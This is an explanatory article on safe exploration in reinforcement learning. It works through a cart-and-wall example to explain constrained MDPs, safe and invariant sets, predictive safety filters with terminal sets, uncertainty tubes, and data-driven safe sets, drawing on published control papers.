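# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with terminal sets and safe sets estimated from data

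## What does it mean for a learning controller to explore safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves at a task by trial and error. At each time step, the controller observes the *state* of a system, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. The system's *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The controller chooses actions using its *policy*, a rule that maps states to actions. It learns by changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In each training *epoch*, the controller refits its policy to the data collected so far, then acts for a while and records what happens.

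For example, a cart on a straight track has a state made up of its position p and speed v. Its action is a push u between −1 and 1, and its dynamics are p' = p + v and v' = v + u, where the prime marks the value one step later. A wall limits the position to p ≤ 10. If the reward favours reaching the wall quickly, the best policy is to drive fast and brake late, and a learner that does not know how strongly the cart brakes has to find out how late it can brake.

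Conventional algorithms learn by trial and error. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a cart that has hit the wall at speed 5. An accurate simulator removes the problem, because the learner can crash in it without doing damage. But Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) observe in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that robots and self-driving cars rarely have such a simulator, and that even a policy trained in one meets unfamiliar conditions when it continues learning on the real machine.

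The learner can also build its own substitute by fitting a *learned dynamics model* to recorded transitions. This model is a function, now often a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The learner can then try a risky manoeuvre in the model before trying it on the real system. However, the model is accurate near its training data and less accurate farther from them. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by plotting a model's error next to the data that trained it. Worse, a policy optimised against the model tends to settle on actions that look good only because of the model's errors, a failure called model exploitation.

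To improve, the learner needs data from states it has not visited, where its predictions are least reliable. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, say that new data should come from regions where the model is uncertain, but only from states from which the system can still return to safety.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

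Much of the research that carries the label "safe reinforcement learning" makes a weaker demand than the name suggests. Its standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost c to the reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[ Σ γ^h c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ ξ.

Here E is the average over runs, h counts the steps of a run, s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h, γ discounts later steps, and ξ is the budget. For the cart, suppose c is 1 at every step with p > 10 and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. With a budget of 0.1, a policy that spends a single step beyond the wall in one run out of ten is admissible, even though it crashes about a hundred times in a thousand runs.

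The stricter formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues drops the sum and the average:

P[ c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for every step h.

With ξ = 0, a policy with any chance of crossing the wall fails the test. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an average constraint with a budget of exactly zero has the same effect, because costs are never negative and so average zero only if every cost is zero. The mathematical difference between the two constraints therefore depends partly on how their limits are set.

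Another gap is that a constrained algorithm typically satisfies its limit once training has converged but, as Gronauer and colleagues stress, not necessarily before then. Yang, Zheng and Li distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, even early in training. An emergency-braking task in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how unsafe early policies can be. A car must stop before an obstacle, and a policy trains under the rule that the next ten predicted steps stay free of collisions. After 10 iterations, the policy still crashes from fast starts where a good driver could have stopped in time. After 10,000 iterations, it avoids nearly every avoidable crash. The crashes during training are harmless in simulation but would be real on a road.

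The two gaps are independent, and published work covers several of the possible combinations. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) lets the learner violate its constraints during training as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) aims to prevent violations during learning as well, but it constrains only an average, so individual runs may fail. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to satisfy the constraints with probability one, both during training and after. The term "safe exploration" does not indicate which combination a paper addresses. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses it to mean keeping to the limits of a constrained Markov decision process while collecting data, and accepts that the learner will fail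 a few times.

A bound on the probability that a run ever breaks a rule falls between a constraint on an average and a guarantee of certainty. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to get such a bound from an average constraint. For a run of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. A run with n unsafe steps then has a total cost of n − δ, so if the average total cost is at most zero, the average of n is at most δ. Every run that breaks the rule has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of such a run is also at most δ. (With discounting, the bound loosens by an amount of order δT(1−γ).) However, a policy can meet the probability bound and still violate the average constraint. If δ = 0.1, a policy that crosses the wall in one run out of a hundred, and then stays beyond it for 20 steps, easily meets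 the bound with a failure probability of 1 per cent, but it violates the constraint because it averages 0.2 unsafe steps per run.

Oh and colleagues prove that the strict demand need not reduce performance, even though it forbids the learner to try some actions. Suppose a safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out, and replaces the action only when it would make it possible to force a later failure. Then an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter, and the filtered policy's return can come arbitrarily close to the best that any safe policy can achieve. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which requires exact knowledge of which states are safe. A learner that has only an estimate may lose return for every safe state it wrongly excludes.

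### From legal states to safe states

The *constraint set* contains the states that break no rule at this moment. For the cart, these are all pairs (p, v) with p ≤ 10. A state in this set can still lead to a violation that the cart cannot avoid. At (0, 5) the cart is ten units from the wall but needs 15 units to stop, so even under full braking it moves to 5, then 9, then 12. At (0, 4) full braking takes it to 4, 7, 9 and 10, and it stops exactly at the limit.

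The *safe set* contains the states from which some controller can keep the system in the constraint set for ever. For the cart it takes only a few lines to derive. Full braking from a whole-number speed v ≥ 0 covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v+1)/2 units, so the cart comes to rest at

s = p + v(v+1)/2.

If s ≤ 10, the cart never passes 10 on the way and can afterwards stand still for ever. If s > 10, nothing helps: no push lowers the speed by more than 1 per step, so after k steps the speed is at least v − k, and after v steps the position is at least s. The safe set for whole-number speeds towards the wall is therefore exactly

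p + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10.

A cart rolling away from the wall is safe anywhere in the constraint set. At fractional speeds, the stopping distance is a linear interpolation between its values at the whole-number speeds just below and above.

The resting point s also shows which actions are safe. Full braking leaves s unchanged, coasting moves it forward by v, and a full push moves it forward by 2v + 1. From (0, 3), where s is 6, the cart can safely coast, which moves s to 9, but it cannot safely push at full strength, which would move s to 13. At (0, 4), full braking is the only safe action.

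An *invariant set* is a set that the system never leaves under a given controller, so it depends on the controller. Suppose a controller brakes at half strength, reducing the cart's speed by ½ at each step until it stops. From speed v, the cart needs v² + v/2 units to stop, so the states this controller can keep safe form a smaller set than the safe set. This is a *backup controller*, a simple controller that keeps the system safe within a small region but is often poor at the task.

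| Speed v | Full-braking distance | Largest safe position | Largest position that half-strength braking can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | −8 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 | −17.5 |

If a set satisfies the constraints and is invariant under some controller, it lies inside the safe set, because that controller can keep the system there indefinitely. We can therefore use the half-strength brake to show that (0, 2) is safe without computing the true boundary of the safe set, but we cannot use it to show that (0, 3) is safe, even though it is.

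Real machines are subject to disturbances, so the definitions have to allow for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) uses *robust* invariance, which means that from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set under every disturbance within a known bound. If the disturbances have no bound, safety cannot be guaranteed for ever. For that case, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) only requires the system to stay within the rules with high probability over a finite number of steps.

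Terminology varies a good deal between papers. Eisele and colleagues call their safe set a viability kernel, and they use "safe state" for any state that is not yet a failure, including states from which failure is unavoidable. Oh and colleagues use the term "maximal controlled-invariant safe set". In their feasibility tutorial, Yang and colleagues use "maximum endlessly feasible region" and prove that this region contains exactly the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint at every future step.

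The braking task in that tutorial is the same problem as the cart in different units, with steps of 0.1 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s². The tutorial draws the boundary of the safe set at a distance of v²/20 metres, the textbook formula for continuous braking. But its simulated car, like the cart, travels each tenth of a second at its old speed before the brake takes effect, which adds v/20 metres at whole-number speeds. From 10 m/s the car needs 5.5 metres to stop, while the formula gives 5, so a car 5.2 metres from the obstacle at that speed is safe according to the formula but hits the obstacle. The error is harmless in an illustration, but it classes unsafe states as safe, and it arises in about the simplest system possible, with dynamics that everybody knows.

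### What the learner must know beforehand

Deriving the cart's safe set required exact knowledge of the dynamics. A learner lacks exact knowledge but still needs some. From (9, 1), the cart moves to 10 on the next step whatever action it takes, and only full braking, u = −1, makes it stop there. Without information about which way u = −1 pushes, a learner has no basis for choosing it, and any other action takes the cart past the wall. Yang, Zheng and Li make the general point that without some model, the only way to learn about a dangerous transition is to experience it. A learner without a model might survive by luck, but its safety cannot be guaranteed.

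The same difficulty arises under weaker safety requirements. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* acknowledges that training from scratch without failures is impossible if the environment's only safety signal is a flag when a failure happens. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* sets a limit only on an average. It aims for zero violation when the learner already has a policy that stays strictly below that limit, but only for bounded violation when the learner just knows that such a policy exists.

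The usual remedy is a backup controller. Gronauer and colleagues assume one that keeps the system within the constraints from any state in some starting region, and they require every run to begin there. The learner can then always fall back on this controller, provided that it never goes too far to return to that region. In their experiments, they used standard linear controllers that stabilise the system but do the task badly, and they argue that a few attempts are enough to design one. Moldovan and Abbeel had already required a guaranteed return to the initial safe state in 2012, whereas the methods in this family require a plan that ends in a terminal set.

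The same controller also supplies safe starting data. Gronauer and colleagues collected 8,000 transitions per task, which takes less than three minutes on a machine that records 50 measurements a second. Some rival methods also need recordings of failures, which is a problem if the robot is expensive. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues explicitly assume that a model trained on the starting data is already accurate throughout the region that the initial controller keeps invariant. Whether this holds depends on both the data and the network, and a controller that hardly moves the system may not produce varied enough data.

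The other kind of help is a rough model. Yang, Zheng and Li define this as a model that assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. It is *well calibrated* if the true next state always belongs to that set, so a plan that is safe for every possibility is safe in reality. Suppose the cart's learner knows only that full braking reduces the speed by between ½ and 1 at each step. It has to assume ½, so its *estimated safe set*, its current guess at the safe set, follows the last column of the table. The cart may start from (0, 2) but not from (0, 3). This uncertainty limits where the cart may go but does not make it unsafe. If the true reduction were 0.4, the model would not be well calibrated, and the same calculation would approve states from which the cart cannot stop.

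The physics model that Gronauer and colleagues add in some experiments is rough in another sense, because its parameters are off by 20 per cent and the neural networks learn to correct it. The correction can improve the predictions, but a single wrong model with a learned correction does not give a set that is guaranteed to contain the true model.

If the cart's learner brakes fully from (0, 2) and measures the result, it finds that the brake reduces speed by 1 per step, and its estimate can then grow to include (0, 4). Including (0, 4) assumes that the brake works the same at speed 4 as at speed 2, which no test at speed 2 can confirm.

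## Why must each plan end in a terminal set, and which set should come first?

A few lines of algebra gave the cart's safe set, but few machines allow such a derivation. A learner can still check actions one at a time by searching for a plan that starts with the action, breaks no constraint and ends in a *terminal set*, a region where some controller can keep the system safe for ever. If such a plan exists, the learner can take the action and still reach the terminal set safely by following the rest of the plan.

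A *predictive safety filter* runs this search at every step, between the learner and the machine. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, proposed it for linear systems, and Gronauer and colleagues state a version for nonlinear ones that is easier to read. When the learner proposes an action u_L in state x, the filter solves this problem:

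minimise ‖u_L − a_0‖² over a_0, …, a_{N−1}, subject to

z_0 = x

z_{k+1} = f(z_k, a_k) for k = 0, …, N − 1

a_k ∈ U for k = 0, …, N − 1

z_k ∈ X for k = 0, …, N

z_N ∈ T.

The filter chooses the actions a_0 to a_{N−1}, and the model f predicts the states z_1 to z_N that follow. The number of steps N is the *horizon*. The first line keeps a_0, the action the machine will carry out, as close as possible to the learner's. If the learner's action can begin an acceptable plan, the filter passes it on unchanged. The next two lines require the plan to start in the measured state and follow the model. U contains the actions the machine can perform, and X is the constraint set. The last line requires the final state to lie in the terminal set T.

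The objective leaves out every action after a_0, because those actions are needed only to show that the system can return to the terminal set. The system carries out a_0, and at the next step the filter plans again from the new state. The system can therefore run for hours without entering the terminal set, as long as it is always able to reach it.

The safe action closest to the learner's action can perform poorly. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a point that moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1 and must not go below 0. The reward is 2 at position −1, 1 at position 1, and 0 everywhere else. A learner at 0 that ignores the constraint proposes moving to −1. The nearest safe action is 0, so the point never moves, although a step to the right would give a reward of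 1. To avoid this, the paper uses a single optimisation that plans one trajectory for performance and another for safety, and forces both to begin with the same action. A learner that trains with the filter in place may also learn to leave 0 by itself, because it can observe that proposing −1 gives no reward. The theorem by Oh and colleagues on filtered learning concerns that case.

### What happens without the last line

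Suppose the filter drops the terminal condition and only checks that the next three positions do not exceed 10. The cart starts from rest at 0, and the learner always asks for a full push. The filter approves three pushes, which take the cart to (3, 3). There it replaces the push with half-strength braking, because a plan through positions 6, 8.5 and 10 stays within the limit. But that plan reaches 10 at a speed of at least ½. One step later, at (6, 2.5), the cart has no acceptable three-step plan, because even full braking takes it to 8.5, 10 and 10.5.

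Every action before this crash came with a plan that obeyed all the constraints. The planner would have detected the danger with a horizon longer than the longest possible stop, but a designer who does not know how well the brakes work cannot say how long that is. With a terminal set, the designer does not need to know this, because a controller can keep the system in the set after step N.

Some controllers do not need a terminal set. *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees* (Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen, 2019) presents a controller that uses a learned model to steer a system towards a fixed target. It guarantees that the system satisfies its constraints, although its optimisation problem contains no terminal set. The drawback is that the controller may work from a smaller set of states. Its objective also pulls the system towards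 the target at every step. A safety filter's objective is instead to follow whatever the learner proposes, so something else has to keep the plan close to safety.

### The cart with a horizon of three

We now restore the last line, with N = 3 and "at rest before the wall" (v = 0 and p ≤ 10) as the terminal set. The cart can stay in any of these states by not pushing. After a_0, two actions remain to bring the cart to rest, and each can reduce its speed by at most 1, so the speed after a_0 can be at most 2. A cart that starts from rest therefore never exceeds speed 2, whatever actions the learner proposes. The table shows a run in which the learner proposes a full push at every step.

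| Step | State (p, v) | Filter's action | Position where the plan can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | (5, 2) | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | (7, 2) | −1 | 10 |
| 6 | (9, 1) | −1 | 10 |
| 7 | (10, 0) | 0 | 10 |

The speed limit adds no steps on this short track, since no driver could come to rest at the wall in fewer than seven. From a start 50 units away, the filtered cart needs 27 steps, while a driver who used the whole safe set would need 15.

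### Why a plan now guarantees a plan later

*Recursive feasibility* means that if the filter's problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof builds the next plan from the current one. Suppose the filter has found actions a_0, …, a_{N−1} that lead through z_1, …, z_N, and the machine carries out a_0.

1. The model predicts accurately, so the machine arrives exactly at z_1.
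2. From there, the remaining actions a_1, …, a_{N−1} lead to z_N. The filter has already checked these actions and states, so they satisfy the constraints.
3. The new plan needs one more action. Since z_N lies in the terminal set, a controller exists there that respects the action limits and never leaves the set. Its action b leads from z_N to another state in the set.
4. The terminal set lies inside the constraint set, so the new final state breaks no rule. The plan a_1, …, a_{N−1}, b therefore meets every line of the problem.

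The same argument applies at each later step. In the table, the plan at step 4 is to coast once and brake twice. At step 5, the two braking actions remain, and standing still completes the new plan.

The third step assumes that the terminal set is invariant. If the set only lies inside the safe set, its controller keeps the system within the constraints, but the system may leave the terminal set, and the filter's problem may then have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system still stays safe if the filter keeps its last successful plan. When the problem has no solution, the machine carries out a_1 from that plan, then a_2, and so on. If the plan runs out before the filter finds a new one, the system has reached the terminal set, and the controller for that set takes over. This controller can continue indefinitely because the terminal set lies inside the safe set. If the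 first attempt to plan fails, the same controller takes over immediately, provided that the run starts in the terminal set.

The fallback also protects against solver failures, since the solver can miss a plan that exists when the model is nonlinear. Gronauer and colleagues report that their solver usually failed in at most 2 per cent of time steps, but in the worst case, on a two-joint robot arm, it failed in about 39 per cent. After N failures in a row, their program turns the constraints into penalties and keeps optimising, whereas the argument above assumes that the backup controller takes over. They offer the induction as an intuition for their safety claim and support the claim with experiments.

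### Tubes: planning with a model that is slightly wrong

No real machine arrives exactly at z_1. Suppose an unpredictable disturbance changes the cart's speed by up to 0.1 at every step. If the cart applies its planned pushes without correcting for the errors, its position can be off by 0.3 after three steps and by 4.5 after ten.

Feedback keeps the error small if the cart subtracts its position error and twice its speed error from each planned push. This cancels each disturbance within two further steps, so the position stays within 0.1 of the plan and the speed within 0.2, however long the plan is. The corrections can use up to 0.3 units of push, so the planner may only use pushes between −0.7 and 0.7. To allow for the position error, it must also treat the wall as if it were at 9.9.

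The sets around the planned states form a *tube*, which should contain every state the real system could reach. The stricter limits on the plan are called *tightened constraints*. The first premise of the proof then becomes weaker, because the machine only has to arrive somewhere inside the tube. So the whole last set of the tube, not just its centre, must fit into the terminal set.

Tightening can restrict the planner considerably. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulate a mass on a damped spring, using a model whose parameters are off by 20 per cent. They compute the tube's cross-section from 600 measured prediction errors. The matrices they report imply that the mass can stray 0.15 from its planned position, where the constraint allows positions between −1 and 1. The corrections may need up to 1.4 units of force, which leaves the planner 1.1 of the 2.5 units the actuator can deliver.

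#### Carrying ellipsoids forward

Their tube has the same cross-section everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the place where the model is least accurate. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the width depend on the model's uncertainty along the plan. They split the dynamics into a rough prior model and an unknown error, which they learn with a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action, and σ is small near the data.

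Each set in their tube is an ellipsoid with a centre c and a shape matrix Q:

E(c, Q) = { x : (x − c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ 1 }.

To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the method first replaces the prior model with its linear approximation at the centre. Matrices A and B describe how the next state responds to small changes in state and action, and K is the feedback matrix. The centre moves to the model's prediction, and the shape matrix changes from Q to H Q Hᵀ, where H = A + BK. A suitable K makes the ellipsoid shrink in this part of the calculation.

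They then add a box that covers everything the linear approximation misses. Its half-width in each direction is

βσ + L₁ r²/2 + L₂ r.

The first term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty, scaled by a factor β. The distance r measures how far states and actions in the current ellipsoid can lie from its centre. L₁ limits how sharply the prior model curves, and L₂ limits how fast the unknown error can change. The sum of an ellipsoid and a box is not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses the sum in a slightly larger ellipsoid and repeats the procedure for the next step.

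Ellipsoids make the constraints easy to check. A limit of the form hᵀx ≤ b holds everywhere in the ellipsoid if hᵀc + √(hᵀQh) ≤ b. For the cart's wall, the square root is the ellipsoid's half-width in position, so the centre must be at least that far below 10.

The guarantee covers a whole run. If the unknown error is smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process, it lies within βσ of the prediction everywhere and after every update, with a probability the designer chooses. The fallback argument then implies that, with at least the same probability, the system never breaks a constraint. A limit on the failure probability of each step is much weaker. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, 63 per cent of runs would fail within 100 steps.

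This argument also holds if the model changes during a run. A refitted model may no longer certify the old plan, but the bounds that certified it remain valid, so the machine can still carry it out.

Gronauer and colleagues similarly propagate ellipsoids through neural networks. They train an ensemble of five networks on the same dynamics and require all five tubes to satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set. However, their formulas omit the linearisation error. They also use the predicted covariance directly as the shape matrix, so each new ellipsoid extends one standard deviation along each axis. In two dimensions, such an ellipse contains only 39 per cent of a Gaussian distribution. Their tubes therefore describe likely states, and the guarantee depends on a separate assumption that the ensemble captures the real trajectory.

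### What the terminal set achieved in experiments

Koller and colleagues tested their method in 2018 on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a prior model that ignored friction and underestimated the mass. The learner began with 25 samples from the region where a backup controller balances the pendulum. They placed no constraint on the pendulum's angle or speed, so only the terminal condition kept it from falling.

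The 2019 paper compares the method with a planner that has no terminal condition and no fallback plan. In the test, a cart must carry an upright pole from −2 to 2.6 along a rail that ends at 3, without letting the pole hit the floor. The comparison planner enforces the constraints approximately, through probabilities. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes, or 48 runs.

| Steps planned for performance | Failures without a return plan | Failures with a two-step return plan | Final cost without | Final cost with |
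|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over successful runs, so the figures for the comparison planner leave out its crashes. Koller and colleagues say it failed at 5 steps because it did not account for later consequences, as in the cart's crash at 10.5. At 15 steps, they suspect that the solver often found no plan and the planner had nothing to fall back on. None of the 48 runs with a return plan failed, though the true failure rate could still be several per cent. The return plan worsened performance by about 7 per cent at 15 steps, but quadrupled the cost at 10 steps.

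The experiments do not fully meet the conditions of the proof. The theoretical value of β is very conservative, so the experiments fix it at 2. More importantly, both papers obtain the pendulum's terminal set from the true region in which the backup controller works. A designer can get this region from a simulation, but on a real machine would have to establish it without knowing the dynamics.

### What newer tubes change

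The distance r in the formula for the box causes trouble. A larger ellipsoid makes r larger, which makes the next ellipsoid larger still. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, avoid this growth by fixing the shape of the tube before operation and predicting only its size R, a single number:

dR/dt = −(ρ − L) R + G w + D.

Here ρ is the rate at which the feedback pulls nearby trajectories together, and L measures how strongly the unknown part of the dynamics can push them apart. The model's error bound w, scaled by G, and the disturbance D widen the tube. If ρ exceeds L and the error bound stays constant, R settles at (Gw + D)/(ρ − L).

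Dubied and colleagues compared the two tubes on a simulated quadrotor that flies over a hill, where air pushed back from the ground adds an unknown force. The ellipsoids of the 2018 method diverged after about one second, while the new tube stayed bounded over the full 7.5-second horizon. This is a single example, and the comparison leaves out a variant from the 2019 paper that also linearises the learned part and may be less cautious.

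The second change concerns learning during operation. A fallback plan keeps the system safe when a refitted model can no longer certify it, but the filter may then find no new plan for some time. Dubied and colleagues keep several earlier models and use only the range of values that all their error bounds allow, which cannot widen as data arrive. The planner may also mix the predictions of old and new models, so it can always reproduce its previous plan. The planning problem therefore remains solvable with high probability. On the quadrotor, learning during the flight shortened the time to the terminal set by 6 per cent and reduced the tracking cost by 9 per cent.

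The new method requires the designer to compute a suitable tube shape and feedback law in advance, and for some systems this computation has no solution. The test also uses the true force to set the limit on how steeply the unknown force varies, and it assumes β = 3 without deriving it. Like the pendulum experiments, it therefore uses knowledge that a learner on a real machine would lack.

### Choosing the first terminal set

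The proofs accept any terminal set that meets their premises, however small. The designer has to find one before the learner has explored anything.

| First terminal set | What the designer needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | A state that a constant action can hold | A tiny target, which needs a margin if there are disturbances |
| Level set of a stabilising linear controller | A linear model near the equilibrium and a bound on its errors | Coverage only where the linear model is adequate |
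| Region held by a backup controller | A working controller and knowledge of where it works | Tests or analysis to establish the region |
| Convex hull of starting states | Recorded starts that a backup controller can handle | Often a small region, with no proof that every state in it is safe |

An equilibrium is the terminal set that requires the least knowledge of the system. A cart at rest anywhere before the wall is in equilibrium, and the designer needs to know only where the wall is and that a cart without a push keeps its speed. Disturbances prevent the cart from standing exactly still, so the terminal set must be a small region around the equilibrium. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the tube's cross-section, centred on the equilibrium, is a trivial choice that always works. With this set and a horizon of 20, their filter kept the mass on the spring within its limits and changed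 the input only near the edge of the safe region. Without the filter, the same input broke the constraints within the first few steps. Dubied and colleagues also end their plans at an equilibrium, provided the tube there has stopped growing and still fits inside the constraints.

A level set extends the target to states near the equilibrium. The designer fits a linear controller and looks for a quadratic function xᵀPx that never increases under that controller near the edge of the set. The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 then form an invariant ellipsoid, because leaving it would require the function to rise above 1. The cross-section in the spring example is such a set. The ellipsoid must fit inside the constraints and is symmetric about the equilibrium, so a nearby limit on one side also restricts it on the other.

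A backup controller may work far beyond the region where a linear analysis can prove that it does, but it is difficult to find out how far. In 2018, Koller and colleagues required the controller to keep the system inside the terminal set once it started there. A year later, they only required it to keep such a system within the constraints. The weaker condition is easier to meet because a pendulum that starts near the edge of the set may swing out a little before it settles. But it does not provide the invariance used in step 3 of the proof, so the guarantee then depends on the fallback plan.

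Gronauer and colleagues need no analysis to construct their terminal set. They use the *convex hull* of the starting states in their recorded data, which is the smallest convex set that contains those states. The backup controller has handled each starting state, but nobody has tested the states in between. For example, if a robot starts at the same speed on either side of a pillar, the hull includes states just in front of the pillar at that speed, which may be unsafe. Gronauer and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the hull lies inside the safe set. The backup controller may also leave the hull, so their argument depends on the fallback plan too.

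### How the horizon and the terminal set limit exploration

The terminal set's N-step *controllable set* contains every state from which the system can reach the terminal set within N steps without breaking a constraint. The filter can find a plan only from these states. After each approved action, N − 1 steps of the plan remain, so the learner visits only states from which it can return to the terminal set in N − 1 steps.

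For the cart, this produced the speed limit of 2. In general the limit is N − 1, so with N = 1 the cart would never move. Adding moving states to the terminal set raises the limit. If the set includes every state that the half-strength brake can handle, the speed limit disappears, because far from the wall this brake can handle any speed. At speed 5, the last acceptable position is −17.5 with the half-strength brake alone. Using three steps of full braking first moves it to −7, close to the true limit of −5.

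The convex hull of starting states can be far more restrictive. If all recorded runs began at rest between positions 0 and 5, each plan must bring the cart back to rest in that interval. With a horizon of N = 3, the cart can then never reach position 6, although the wall is at 10. Raising N to 5 would move this limit to 9. Keeping N at 3 but including starts up to position 7 would move it to 8.

A longer horizon can help, and with an exact model its only drawback is extra computation. With an uncertain model, each extra step also widens the tube, until its last ellipsoid no longer fits into the terminal set. In the pendulum experiments, Koller and colleagues let the learner pick the most informative state and action for which a return plan existed, and varied the horizon from 1 to 5. With a horizon of 1, the samples clustered around the upright position and soon added little information to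 the model. A horizon of 4 gave the most information. At 5, the predicted uncertainty was so large that exploration slowed, especially at the beginning.

The best horizon also depends on how much the model has already learned. In runs without resets, Koller and colleagues found that horizons of 3 and 4 performed about equally well after 50 samples, but 4 did clearly better after 200. They suggest lengthening the horizon whenever the current one stops yielding information. Gronauer and colleagues found that longer horizons could speed up learning on their own pendulum task but led to more constraint violations. Their method therefore also enlarges the terminal set as data come in, which lets the learner go farther without planning more steps ahead.

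## How can visited states be turned into a larger safe set?

A learner can enlarge its terminal set with evidence from its own runs. If the system has returned to safety from some state, or had a plan that would have taken it back, later plans can end at that state instead of reaching the original terminal set. But every state in the new terminal set must still have a controller that can take over from there. Runs provide evidence only about individual states, whereas a planner works best with a continuous region, so the safety of the larger set depends heavily on how a method decides which states in between to include.

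### Keeping the states of completed runs

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, leave the gaps unfilled. They consider a machine that repeats a task, always from the same starting state and with the same target equilibrium. Their controller uses *model predictive control*. Like a safety filter, it makes a new N-step plan at every step, but it minimises the cost of the task instead of staying close to a learner's action.

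The controller stores the states and actions of every run that reached the equilibrium. These states form the *sampled safe set*, and every later plan must end at one of them. Each stored state is safe because the actions that followed it led to the equilibrium without breaking a constraint. The designer therefore does not have to compute controllable sets, which is difficult for nonlinear dynamics, but must supply a first successful run. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest following a path at very low speed.

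The proof of recursive feasibility works as before, except that the extra action comes from a stored run. If a plan ends at a stored state, the controller can extend it with the action taken there in the earlier run, which leads to another stored state. A new run can always begin because the first N steps of an earlier run are a feasible plan. The proof covers nonlinear dynamics, but it assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

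The controller also stores the cost of finishing the run from each state and adds it to the cost of any plan that ends there. Since it can always repeat an old run, no run has a higher cost than the previous one.

For example, suppose the cart must travel from rest at 0 to rest at the wall as quickly as possible. On a cautious first run, it pushes once, coasts at speed 1 and brakes at the end, which takes 11 steps. On the second run, with N = 3, the cart is allowed to reach (1, 2) and from there can plan to push once and brake twice, ending at (8, 1), a state from the first run. The second run reaches speed 3 and takes seven steps, the fewest possible. It adds (1, 2), (3, 3) and (6, 2) to the stored states.

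The terminal set consists of isolated points, so the solver has to choose which one the planned trajectory will end at. This discrete choice makes the problem slow to solve even when the dynamics are linear.

### Filling the gaps in a linear system

In a linear system, the next state is Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. The cart is an example. For such systems, Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, replaced the stored points with their convex hull. Any state x in the hull is a mixture of stored states x_i, with weights λ_i that are not negative and add up to 1:

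x = Σ λ_i x_i.

Let u_i be the action that followed x_i, and x_i⁺ the state it led to. The controller can mix the stored actions with the same weights, u = Σ λ_i u_i, which gives

Ax + Bu = Σ λ_i (Ax_i + Bu_i) = Σ λ_i x_i⁺.

The next state is a mixture of stored states, so it also lies in the hull. The hull is therefore invariant under a controller that mixes stored actions. If the constraints on states and actions are convex, the mixtures satisfy them too.

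In its slow first run, the cart got a full push at (0, 0) and braked fully at (9, 1). Halfway between these two states is (4.5, 0.5), and the average of the two actions is to coast. Coasting from there takes the cart to (5, 0.5), halfway between the next states, (0, 1) and (10, 0).

Rosolia and Borrelli tested the hull on a system with the same dynamics as the cart, keeping both position and velocity between −4 and 4. They report that using the hull took several orders of magnitude less computation than using isolated points. They also prove that if the runs converge to a fixed trajectory, that trajectory is optimal for the task.

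A safety filter has no task to complete, so Wabersich and Zeilinger instead use the states at which the filter found a plan. They prove that the convex hull of these states is safe if the filter's optimization problem is convex, as it is when the dynamics are linear and the constraints and terminal set are convex.

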